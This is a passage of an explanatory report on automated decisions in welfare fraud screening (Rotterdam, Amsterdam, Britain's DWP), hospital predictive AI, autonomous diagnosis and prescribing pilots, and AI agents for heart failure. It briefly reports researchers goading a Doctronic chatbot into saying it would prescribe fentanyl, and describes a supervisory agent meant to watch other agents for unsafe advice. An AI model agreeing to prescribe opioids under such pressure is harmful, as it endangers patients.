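The exclusion may be a costly mistake. In a separate 2022 study listed by Chicago Booth, Blattner, Nelson and Hartwig estimated that most Americans who do not use formal credit would be worth lending to if lenders knew their true risk. More than 30 million adults are in this position. Even an imperfect automated lender might therefore help them, if the loans are affordable and a wrong prediction does no lasting damage to their credit records.

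Phone lending in East Africa is closer to the claimed pattern. Lenders there accept or refuse people with no repayment history, using software that may be hard to explain. But banks have used statistical scorecards on better-documented customers for decades, so poorer borrowers were not the first to be scored. A missing bank record also does not prove that the data are thin, because a phone can supply hundreds of transactions. Showing that the data are thin would require comparing how accurately lenders predict repayment for phone borrowers and for bank customers, including some of the applicants they normally refuse.

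## Fraud-risk models tested on benefit claimants

Welfare agencies usually have far more information about their clients than phone lenders have about borrowers. Officials in Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, used 315 facts about each welfare claimant, including age, neighbourhood, past relationships and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, to predict who was breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the city's model and training data that the city had released by accident, and published a detailed reconstruction in 2023.

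The city started with records of people it had already investigated, each labelled by whether investigators had found a breach, which could be an honest mistake or deliberate fraud. A learning program used these records to build 500 small decision trees, each asking up to nine questions. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 claimants a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked claimants by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some had to supply bank statements, while others had home visits, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. A small error could lead to a benefit cut, a large repayment demand or the loss of the benefit.

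### How extra checks become extra recorded fraud

A model trained on past investigations depends on whom officials chose to investigate. Suppose a city's northern and southern districts each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom are breaking the rules. If investigators check 400 randomly chosen claimants in the north and 100 in the south, they will find about 40 breaches in the north and 10 in the south. If a developer counts everyone unchecked as honest, the recorded rates are 4% and 1%, and the model will treat northern claimants as four times as risky. The city may then send four-fifths of next year's investigators north. Investigators will again find about 40 breaches in the north and 10 in the south, which will seem to confirm the model.

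Rotterdam avoided this version of the problem by training its model only on people it had investigated. In the example, that would give the correct rate of 10% for both districts. But the bias returns if officials choose whom to investigate differently in each district. Suppose 30% of tips from neighbours are right, while street-wide sweeps find breaches in 10% of cases. If officials rely on tips in the north and sweeps in the south, their files will show three times as many breaches per investigation in the north, although the true rates are equal. Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks, anonymous tips and investigations aimed at particular groups, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports thinks it very likely that this mixture distorted the model, but could not establish which groups it affected.

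Claimants who attract suspicion tend to be over-recorded, the reverse of the under-testing described earlier in hospitals, where records understate illness among the patients doctors test least. The claimants' data are skewed rather than thin, and more records from the same kind of investigation would reproduce the skew. A random sample would help more, because its results do not depend on anyone's suspicions. The claim that automated decisions are made where data are thinnest therefore applies to less of welfare than it first appears to.

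But Rotterdam's data were also thin in places. The city's training set included 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important factor in the scores, and younger people scored higher. Some records also had gaps. Many claimants had a language code of 0, which the city could not explain, and these people were over-represented among the high scorers. Caseworkers were less likely to have written comments about people with poor Dutch, and when the journalists built a profile of a migrant worker, the missing comments raised his score slightly.

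### Two Dutch models without error rates by group

In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority began using a model in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors, and staff checked high-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authority used nationality as a risk factor. The developers chose this input, so a shortage of data on foreign parents does not explain the bias.

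It is not known how many more foreign parents the model wrongly flagged. The Dutch human rights institute found in 2022 that the tax authority's methods had been especially hard on people of foreign origin, who were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax news site. That figure covers the whole anti-fraud operation, including decisions by staff, and Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role in the scandal is unclear. This is partly because of poor records. The Dutch government told parliament in a letter that it could not promise a complete account, since most documents about the model were operational papers that officials had not kept in central archives. These gaps may now count against the tax authority, which has to prove in each complaint that it did not discriminate.

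Lighthouse Reports tested how the Rotterdam model treated different groups by copying the training data, changing one characteristic for everyone in each copy, and counting how many people crossed the high-risk threshold. Women were 1.25 times as likely to cross it as otherwise identical men. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone struggled with Dutch as when everyone spoke it well. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as single Dutch men.

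This method isolates the effect of an input clearly, but it creates some implausible people, such as a pensioner with a toddler. It also measures only who gets flagged. If one group really breaks the rules more often, an accurate model would flag it more often. The city withheld the outcomes of individual investigations on privacy grounds, so the journalists could not calculate false positives by group.

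The model's overall accuracy was poor. According to internal documents, it was 50% better than picking people at random. Investigators found breaches in about 21% of cases in a random sample, so the rate among people the model selected was presumably about 32%. If so, roughly two-thirds of the people it sent for investigation had broken no rule.

Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after other internal checks found bias that the city could not remove. External auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

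### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city wanted the model to avoid bias and to send fewer people to investigators than caseworkers did, with problems found in a larger share of them. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them an explicit demographic characteristic, and a method whose workings staff could inspect. Being flagged did not mean being rejected, but it allowed investigators to demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

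The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The table shows the results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
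| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Among applicants who did not merit investigation, those who were not Dutch were far more likely to be flagged, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because the figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 60% of the others. If those rates are correct, no imperfect model can perform equally for both groups on every measure. But the rates come from judgements that the city admitted were open to interpretation, and earlier caseworkers may have been quicker to suspect foreigners. The tests cannot separate a real difference between the groups from a difference in how staff had treated them.

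City officials chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group because they saw the harm as being investigated without cause. In training, they gave less weight to past cases where a non-Western applicant had merited investigation and more weight to those where one had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. On the earlier applications, the first model had wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones, while the new version did so about equally often. However, the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which already put parents at a disadvantage, grew.

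For about three months in mid-2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications, with real consequences for applicants. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were correct about as often. The city shelved it in November 2023, and Lighthouse Reports published its analysis with partner newsrooms in 2025.

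Distribution shift explains some of the failure. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so the model flagged far too many people. Raising the flagging threshold would have cut the number of investigations but might not have removed the reversed bias. Nobody has fully explained the reversal, though chance could account for part of it, because a short pilot may produce few wrong flags in some groups.

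The city tested for bias, corrected what it found and published the results, which is most of what critics ask of agencies. The correction still did not carry over to new applicants, and an agency that tests only on old cases could easily have missed this. Some agencies do less. France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked its own model for bias.

### Universal Credit in Britain

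Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests, and staff review those it rates high-risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports DWP's test of the model's fairness over the year to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

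The analysis compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often staff then refused the advance. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
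| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP considers a higher referral rate reasonable if the referrals are also more often correct, as they were for the youngest group. The referral rates for claimants over 45 and non-UK nationals did not meet this standard. The department promised to retrain the model but kept it in use, concluding that concerns about discrimination were minimal.

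The department's method does not measure how many honest people in each group are referred. Suppose that 40% of referrals are correct for both UK and non-UK nationals, which is an invented figure. If the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, it will refer 227 of every 10,000 from non-UK nationals. Staff will then review 60 honest requests in the first group and 136 in the second. Whatever the real share of correct referrals, non-UK nationals were at least about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred, and people aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44. Amsterdam tried to close this kind of gap. A wrong referral does less harm in Britain, though, because the median delay was one day when staff approved the advance.

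The cause of the nationality gap is uncertain. IMA (2026), the authority that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited DWP and received assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Other factors may act as proxies for it. DWP attributes the gap to fraudsters lying about their circumstances, which can make false requests resemble genuine requests from particular groups.

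Here, thin data are a problem for the people checking the model. Too few of the claimants it referred had answered the optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, so age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test. The department therefore has no direct evidence on whether the model treats ethnic minorities equally. Its earlier analysis, from February 2024, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Campaigners obtained that analysis through a freedom of information request. Internal papers described in Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* record similar disparities in models that the department was piloting.

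The department's checking procedure has two strengths. Staff don't see the risk score or know that the model made the referral. They also review a random sample of requests rated low-risk, which provides evidence on fraud the model misses and on requests nobody had reason to suspect. Using this sample, the department found that the model was 2.9 times as good at identifying fraud as random selection.

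The savings have been small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. That is at most about £700 per refusal. Schofield said the department's wider controls had prevented much more fraud.

Staff now make the decisions, but the department used to suspend payments automatically when its AI flagged a claim as suspicious. A senior official told MPs in January 2024 that it had dropped the practice after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, Big Issue reported.

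In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals proved justified, and how the results differed between protected groups. In the reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave none of these figures and answered that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The Advances model does refer requests to staff, so the answer seems to depend on not counting their review as an investigation, a distinction that may matter little to a claimant whose payment is held up.

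A month later the department told MPs about a limited live test of another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, where staff check that claimants are receiving the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warn some claimants could be disadvantaged. Leaving decisions to staff offers limited reassurance, because the model influences who is reviewed. The 2025 fairness assessment covers requests for advances, so it cannot show how a model will perform on people who have been claiming for months or years.

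### Caseworkers, random checks and written rules

In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). Whether a halt would help claimants depends on what replaces the models.

Amsterdam offers the most direct comparison with human selection. Its caseworkers were also biased, but in a different way from the models. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with only Dutch nationality somewhat more often than people with another nationality. The first model was more biased than the caseworkers. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers on old applications, but in the pilot it led to more investigations with about the same success rate. Because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers, the city could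 not compare their errors by group during the pilot. On this evidence, human selection did at least as well and led to fewer people being investigated.

Random checks give every claimant the same chance of selection, so each group is investigated in proportion to its size, but they are wasteful. At Rotterdam's 21% rate, investigators choosing at random would check 1,000 people to find 210 breaches, and the other 790 would have done nothing wrong. If the model's flags were right about 32% of the time, officials could find the same 210 breaches by checking about 670 people, of whom about 460 had done nothing wrong. That is a real benefit even from a weak model, but the model also concentrates suspicion on mothers, migrants and people short of money. The case for prediction is stronger with the British model, which performed at 2.9 times the random rate. Keeping some random checks alongside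 it, as DWP does, costs relatively little and shows whether that advantage lasts.

Fraud-risk models based on written rules are harder to compare. Denmark uses an algorithm called "Model Abroad", which takes nationality into account, to find people who have moved away while still claiming benefits. Fortune (2024), citing a report by Amnesty International, said that 90% of opened cases turned out not to be fraud. Without a random sample for comparison, this figure is weak evidence of how well the algorithm works. If 1% of all recipients had moved abroad, a 10% success rate would be ten times better than chance, though 90% of the people investigated would still be innocent.

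HMRC's data matching had the same aim as the Danish algorithm. It needed no training data, so past investigations could not skew it, but most of the families it flagged in Northern Ireland were still eligible. Avoiding a learned model therefore eliminates only one source of error.

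## Surveys and programme records of where AI is used first

American health care has some of the best records of whom AI models were first used on and how much say staff had in the results, because hospitals answer a yearly survey about their software and insurers keep a bill for each AI test they pay for. This information cannot be learned from the error rates of clinical, credit and welfare models.

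### Which hospitals adopted first

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of 2,425 American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of the hospitals using them, 92% forecast how inpatients' health would develop and 79% identified high-risk outpatients. Staff see the forecasts and decide what to do, so the models serve as decision support. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

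The table compares hospitals with fewer and more resources in 2024. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually far from the next hospital.

| Hospitals | Used predictive AI | Users that tested most or all models for accuracy | Users that tested most or all models for bias | All hospitals using AI without testing most of it for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 22% |
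| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 20% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 21% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 21% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 21% |

The last column is the product of the first two. For example, 56% of rural hospitals used predictive AI, and 40% of those, or 22% of all rural hospitals, had not tested most of their models for accuracy.

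Decision support reached better-resourced hospitals first, contrary to a simple reading of the claim. Rural hospitals trailed urban ones by 29 percentage points in 2023 and 25 in 2024.

Poorer hospitals, however, were less able to check the AI they bought. Rural hospitals with predictive AI were less likely than urban ones to have tested it on their own patients, which researchers call local evaluation. But they were also less likely to use AI at all, so in both groups about one hospital in five was running models it had mostly not tested for accuracy. The survey therefore supports only a narrower claim, that when a poorer hospital uses AI, the AI is less likely to have been tested locally.

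Hospitals counted as "not tested" may also include some whose survey respondent didn't know. ONC reports that 15% of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy testing in 2024, and only about 3% said they had tested none of their models. One person, typically the chief information officer, fills in the survey and may not hear about every test. Even so, a hospital that cannot say whether it tested a model is unlikely to be watching it closely.

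### Why published testing rates differ

The *Health Affairs* study that McDill describes found that in 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. ONC's headline figures for 2024 are 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, but most of the difference comes from how the researchers counted.

Hospitals answering the survey report what share of their models they have tested, from "all" to "none". ONC's headline figures include hospitals that tested only a few. The *Health Affairs* figures closely match ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, which were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The "all or most" threshold also fits the researchers' phrase "systematically evaluated" in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

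*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the stricter count for both years and found that testing for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and testing for bias from 45% to 57%. These gains of 8 and 12 points are smaller than the 21 and 30 points that a comparison of the headline figures would suggest. It also found that the share of hospitals unable to say who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% in the same year.

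### Why poorer hospitals lag

Hospitals that build their own models test them more often, perhaps because building and testing take similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In ONC's 2024 data, 55% of hospitals in groups that used predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, compared with 23% of independent hospitals. Paige Nong, who led the *Health Affairs* study, warned that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that may have been designed for very different patients. Hospitals can also have too few records. In the Tennessee network described earlier, the smaller rural hospital would have needed almost ten years to collect enough to readjust a readmission score.

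A hospital can be rural, small, independent and short of money all at once, so the table cannot show which of these matters. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, tried to separate them using survey answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. With the other characteristics held equal, the chance of using predictive AI was:

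- 24 percentage points higher for members of a hospital group;
- 21 points higher for customers of Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records;
- 13 points higher for the most profitable fifth of hospitals;
- eight points lower for critical access hospitals;
- six points lower for hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas.

Location by itself made no difference to whether hospitals used predictive AI, and neither did a high share of patients on Medicaid. Rural hospitals seem to lag because they are often independent, use other software and have little money. A poor patient whose local hospital belongs to a large group may encounter predictive AI as early as anyone, but the model is also more likely to have been tested locally.

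Generative AI, which writes text instead of scoring risk, has spread more evenly. By 2025, 77% of hospitals used it, mostly to draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the appointment. Richwine and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in use between critical access hospitals and others after allowing for other characteristics. They suggest that hospitals see such tools as less risky, and that the tools depend less on well-organised records. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 35.5% of urban hospitals and 25.4% of rural ones had generative AI built into their records system in 2024. After allowing for other characteristics, however, rural hospitals were about as likely as urban ones to be using it or planning to within a year.

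The 2025 figure overstates the growth because it also counts tools outside the records system. Use of tools built into that system rose from 31.5% of hospitals to 61%. Early adopters included hospitals that did not consistently test their predictive models, 28% of which already had built-in generative AI in 2024.

### What the surveys miss

The surveys provide little evidence about how much AI decides without staff. The 2023 and 2024 questions covered models that display a score or recommendation, but not who then makes the decision. Some uses probably leave staff less to decide. Between those years, the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and for scheduling from 51% to 67%. If a model predicts that a patient will miss an appointment and the clinic double-books the slot, the patient may wait longer without learning why. Fierce Healthcare reports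 that hospitals using models for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to report local testing than those using them for inpatient risk. The researchers suspect that managers wrongly consider administrative uses safer.

Only about half of hospitals answered in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that those that did not were more often small, rural and independent, and gave extra weight to similar hospitals that did. If the hospitals with the least AI were also the least likely to respond, the true gap is larger than the survey shows. The surveys also leave out clinics that are not part of a hospital, including many that treat uninsured patients.

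### Autonomous tests already in use

Software that diagnoses without a doctor is a clearer test of high autonomy. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. It analyses photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Patients get the result in a primary care clinic without a doctor reading the images, and those who test positive go on to a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, in the main trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and 90.7% of those without it (specificity). The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

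*Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI devices through U.S. insurance claims* examined 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found AI devices much more likely to be in use in postal areas that had higher incomes, were metropolitan or contained an academic medical centre. Only two kinds of device had passed 10,000 claims, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease. The pattern is some evidence against the claim that AI is used first in poor areas, even though a shortage of eye specialists is one reason the software for diabetic eye disease exists.

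That result covers all the devices together. Coronary software, unlike the eye test, gives its analysis to a doctor, so the two may have different patterns by income. An analysis of the eye test alone, preferably one that includes Medicaid patients, would settle this.

In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues followed almost 16 million adults with private insurance. Only 8,272 of them, about one in 2,000, received a billed AI service between 2018 and 2023, although yearly use grew from 335 services to 6,939. Three-quarters of the services were an analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries. Of the patients, 89% lived in metropolitan areas, close to the roughly 86% of all Americans who do. The data exclude people on Medicaid and people without insurance, who matter most to the claim.

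Wealthy institutions can also bring autonomous tests to poorer patients. Johns Hopkins Medicine, an academic hospital group in Baltimore, introduced the eye test in some of its primary care clinics between 2019 and 2021. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* analyses those clinics' records by the deprivation of patients' neighbourhoods. Postal areas with an academic centre can therefore have high AI use even when some of the people tested are poor.

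### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is letting a chatbot from the startup Doctronic refill prescriptions in a pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reported in 2026 that people still oversaw the chatbot's decisions but that there were plans to make the programme fully autonomous. The state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that there is a reason refills require a doctor's authorisation. Researchers had also goaded a different Doctronic chatbot into saying it would prescribe fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The company's co-founder replied that its system blocks requests for opioids, so the chatbot never prescribed the drug.

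In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with another company, Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a new prescription for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The software thus moves from decision support to autonomy during the pilot.

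Reviewing 500 decisions can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physician found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, the 95% upper limit given by the standard rule of dividing three by the number of cases. If 50 of the 500 patients had dark skin, the limit for that group would be 6%. The stages therefore protect the average patient better than they protect members of small groups. The restriction to low-risk drugs helps everyone because it limits the harm any error can do.

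Officials make a case about places without doctors, but neither pilot closely matches it. A refill is useful only to someone who already has a prescription, so the chatbot's users have seen a prescriber at least once. The patients who benefit most from an instant refill may live two hours from a clinic, or they may be busy office workers in Salt Lake City. Both pilots admit patients by the drug they need, not by where they live or what they earn. Figures on users' addresses and incomes would show whether autonomous prescribing reaches poor or rural patients first.

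In its application for federal rural health money, Utah expressed interest in funding AI-powered refills, according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. That would bring the experiment closer to the claimed pattern, but it is only a proposal, and rural patients would still be joining a scheme that the state had started for everyone.

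### What officials propose for rural patients

The most ambitious proposals single out rural people. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told senators that AI nurses could provide "concierge care" to rural patients. Mehmet Oz leads the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two largest US public insurance schemes. He said at an event on mental health in early 2026 that AI-based avatars were the best way to help some rural communities, "whether you want it or not". He also proposed that robots perform ultrasound scans on pregnant women and report whether the baby is well, without a doctor seeing the image.

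These remarks propose highly autonomous AI, but they do not describe a service that patients can use. Michigan Public's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026) reports that Oz had not given a full plan for carrying out the idea, and that CMS had not confirmed that avatars would become a formal part of its rural strategy. The agency said Oz meant tools that extend the reach of licensed clinicians under their oversight, without replacing them. Some of the proposals also go beyond rural areas. At a conference in March, Oz said officials were in talks to bring AI agents to every beneficiary by the end of 2026, although he cited the shortage of rural doctors as the reason, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

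Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota, objects to treating rural people as "guinea pigs" and fears a two-tier system, with doctors for those who can afford them and software for everyone else. She also doubts that the tools would work where broadband is unreliable. Supporters reply that imperfect care is better than none where doctors are scarce. More than 190 rural hospitals, about a tenth of the total, closed between 2005 and early 2024.

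The National Rural Health Association's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Paper* (2025) describes software that would save clinicians time, warn them when a distant patient's health is declining, and help to read images in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, where rural specialists are scarce. Most of this is decision support, which has so far reached rural hospitals later than urban ones.

### The $50 billion rural programme

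In 2025 Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years, only part of which will go to AI. The same law is expected to cut federal Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade, and the programme was meant to soften the effect on rural areas.

KFF Health News reviewed the states' plans and found that much of the proposed AI would handle paperwork such as medical notes, billing codes, referrals and requests for insurers' approval. Other plans would bring AI closer to decisions about patients. Mississippi wants predictive algorithms to guide ambulance crews on triage, routes and treatment, and New Hampshire describes AI that would identify patients at high risk of harm from their medicines. Kentucky will explore chatbots that coach patients. In most of these examples a clinician would still decide, so AI would be widely used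 in rural care but mostly without high autonomy.

Some hospitals already use AI. A clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, uses it to write notes from recorded appointments, and its surveys of clinicians suggest that this reduced burnout. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology there, does not expect AI to replace staff. He also thinks hospitals at risk of closing probably cannot save enough money with AI to stay open.

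Federal officials have arranged to collect little information on how well these tools work. A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that the agency has no AI-specific reporting requirements, though it is preparing a form on which states will report overall progress and outcomes. Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely providers adopt AI. Vermont, for example, requires organisations that receive money for note-writing software to report how many clinicians and patients the software serves, but not how much time it saves. But Connecticut will track how often AI monitoring devices give accurate alerts, and Texas will require figures on cost savings.

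Adoption counts do not measure errors. Suppose a monitoring tool covers 1,000 rural patients, 50 of whom become seriously ill, and warns staff about 30 of those 50. A state that counts users will report 1,000 patients served. If it checks the alerts, as Connecticut plans to, it will learn how many warnings were right, but it would also need to compare them with later hospital admissions to find the 20 patients the tool missed.

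States have little earlier research on AI in rural health to draw on. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found only 26 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2010 and late April 2025, and 12 of them concerned data systems or research infrastructure rather than predictive models. None covered generative AI, although about a quarter of rural hospitals had it built into their records system by 2024. Rural hospitals adopted these tools later than urban ones, but still before there was much evidence on how they work in rural settings.

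Jordan Everson, who co-authored the hospital surveys and used to work at the federal health department, told KFF Health News that rural organisations run a high risk of signing contracts they will regret. Several states plan to use the programme's money for groups that help rural providers choose, vet or monitor AI tools. An independent hospital that cannot test a model could then rely on a shared team to do it, which would address the weakness identified in the hospital surveys.

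### Autonomous agents for heart failure

The most detailed plan for high autonomy is ADVOCATE, a federal programme to build AI agents that care for people with heart failure between appointments. An agent is software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, such as asking about symptoms and then adjusting treatment. ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, announced the teams in September 2026. It has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme. The agency justifies the programme by the shortage of cardiologists. Nearly half of American counties have none, and it says the resulting delays affect rural and underserved communities most.

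Three companies will build agents that talk to patients and are supposed to provide some care by themselves, calling in the clinical team when needed. At one of them, Updoc, the agent may propose an action, but a set of rules written by clinicians must check the proposal against approved protocols before anything happens. That is a stricter limit than instructing a language model to act safely, but the quality of the rules will depend on how well their writers know the patients. For example, a protocol that calls for a blood test the next day works only if the patient can get there.

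The programme includes several safeguards that the Utah pilots lack:

- The companies must submit an application for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts, which means by about September 2028.
- Stanford University will build a supervisory agent that watches the others for unsafe advice and unfamiliar situations.
- The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently assess the technology and its clinical results.
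- Hospital groups will try out the agents before wider use.

The supervisory agent will first pick out unusual cases, then screen them against rules, and finally send some to a slower AI auditor that gives reasons for each judgement. If the designers define "unusual" mainly from urban patients, the first step could flag many ordinary rural cases, as can happen when software defers uncertain decisions to staff. Those patients would get closer checks but also longer waits. If the designers made the first step flag fewer cases to avoid this, it could miss real errors.

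Two organisations will lead the tests with patients. Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital operator, plans to cover 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. It will start by running agents in shadow mode, making recommendations that nobody acts on, and will also run randomised trials. The group led by Duke University includes five health systems with large rural populations, as well as rural clinics, according to Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*.

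Under this plan, rural patients will be among the first to use the agents, but so will Kaiser's members, who have insurance and access to specialists. Testing on both groups could show whether the agents work less well for rural patients, if the teams recruit enough of them to compare. Mariell Jessup, chief science and medical officer of the American Heart Association, which is part of Duke's group, says that the patients who could benefit most from new technologies too often get them last.

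Duke's sites will test the agents with electronic records from Epic and Oracle, which about 72% of American hospitals used in 2024, according to Everson and colleagues. Hospitals on other systems are often the furthest behind in adopting AI. Only 3% of hospitals using software from CPSI, a smaller supplier, had built-in generative AI that year, compared with 49% of those using Epic. Even if the FDA authorises an agent, hospitals on other systems may have to wait for someone to connect it to their records.

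## Trials of AI where clinicians are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers do much of the work of a family doctor, after three years of study and a year of supervised practice. They treat patients of all ages, often with no senior colleague to ask. Two studies at one chain of clinics have tested whether AI improves the care they give.

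### Two studies at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Whenever the officer finishes part of the record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the tool checks it and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the officer may open, and red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can then ignore.

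*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, made after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the panel still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with AI, compared with about 57% without it.

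Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Because the raters did not know who had used AI, this disagreement probably made a difference between the groups harder to detect rather than creating one. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. The largest improvement, a 32% drop in errors, was in taking the patient's history, where an officer can score better just by writing more down. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

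Penda's managers had to persuade officers to act on the warnings. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed a staff member at each clinic as a coach and showed officers how they ranked against colleagues at resolving red warnings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool but stayed near 40% among the others, for whom the software ran silently in the background. The main results come from this later period, so they reflect the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

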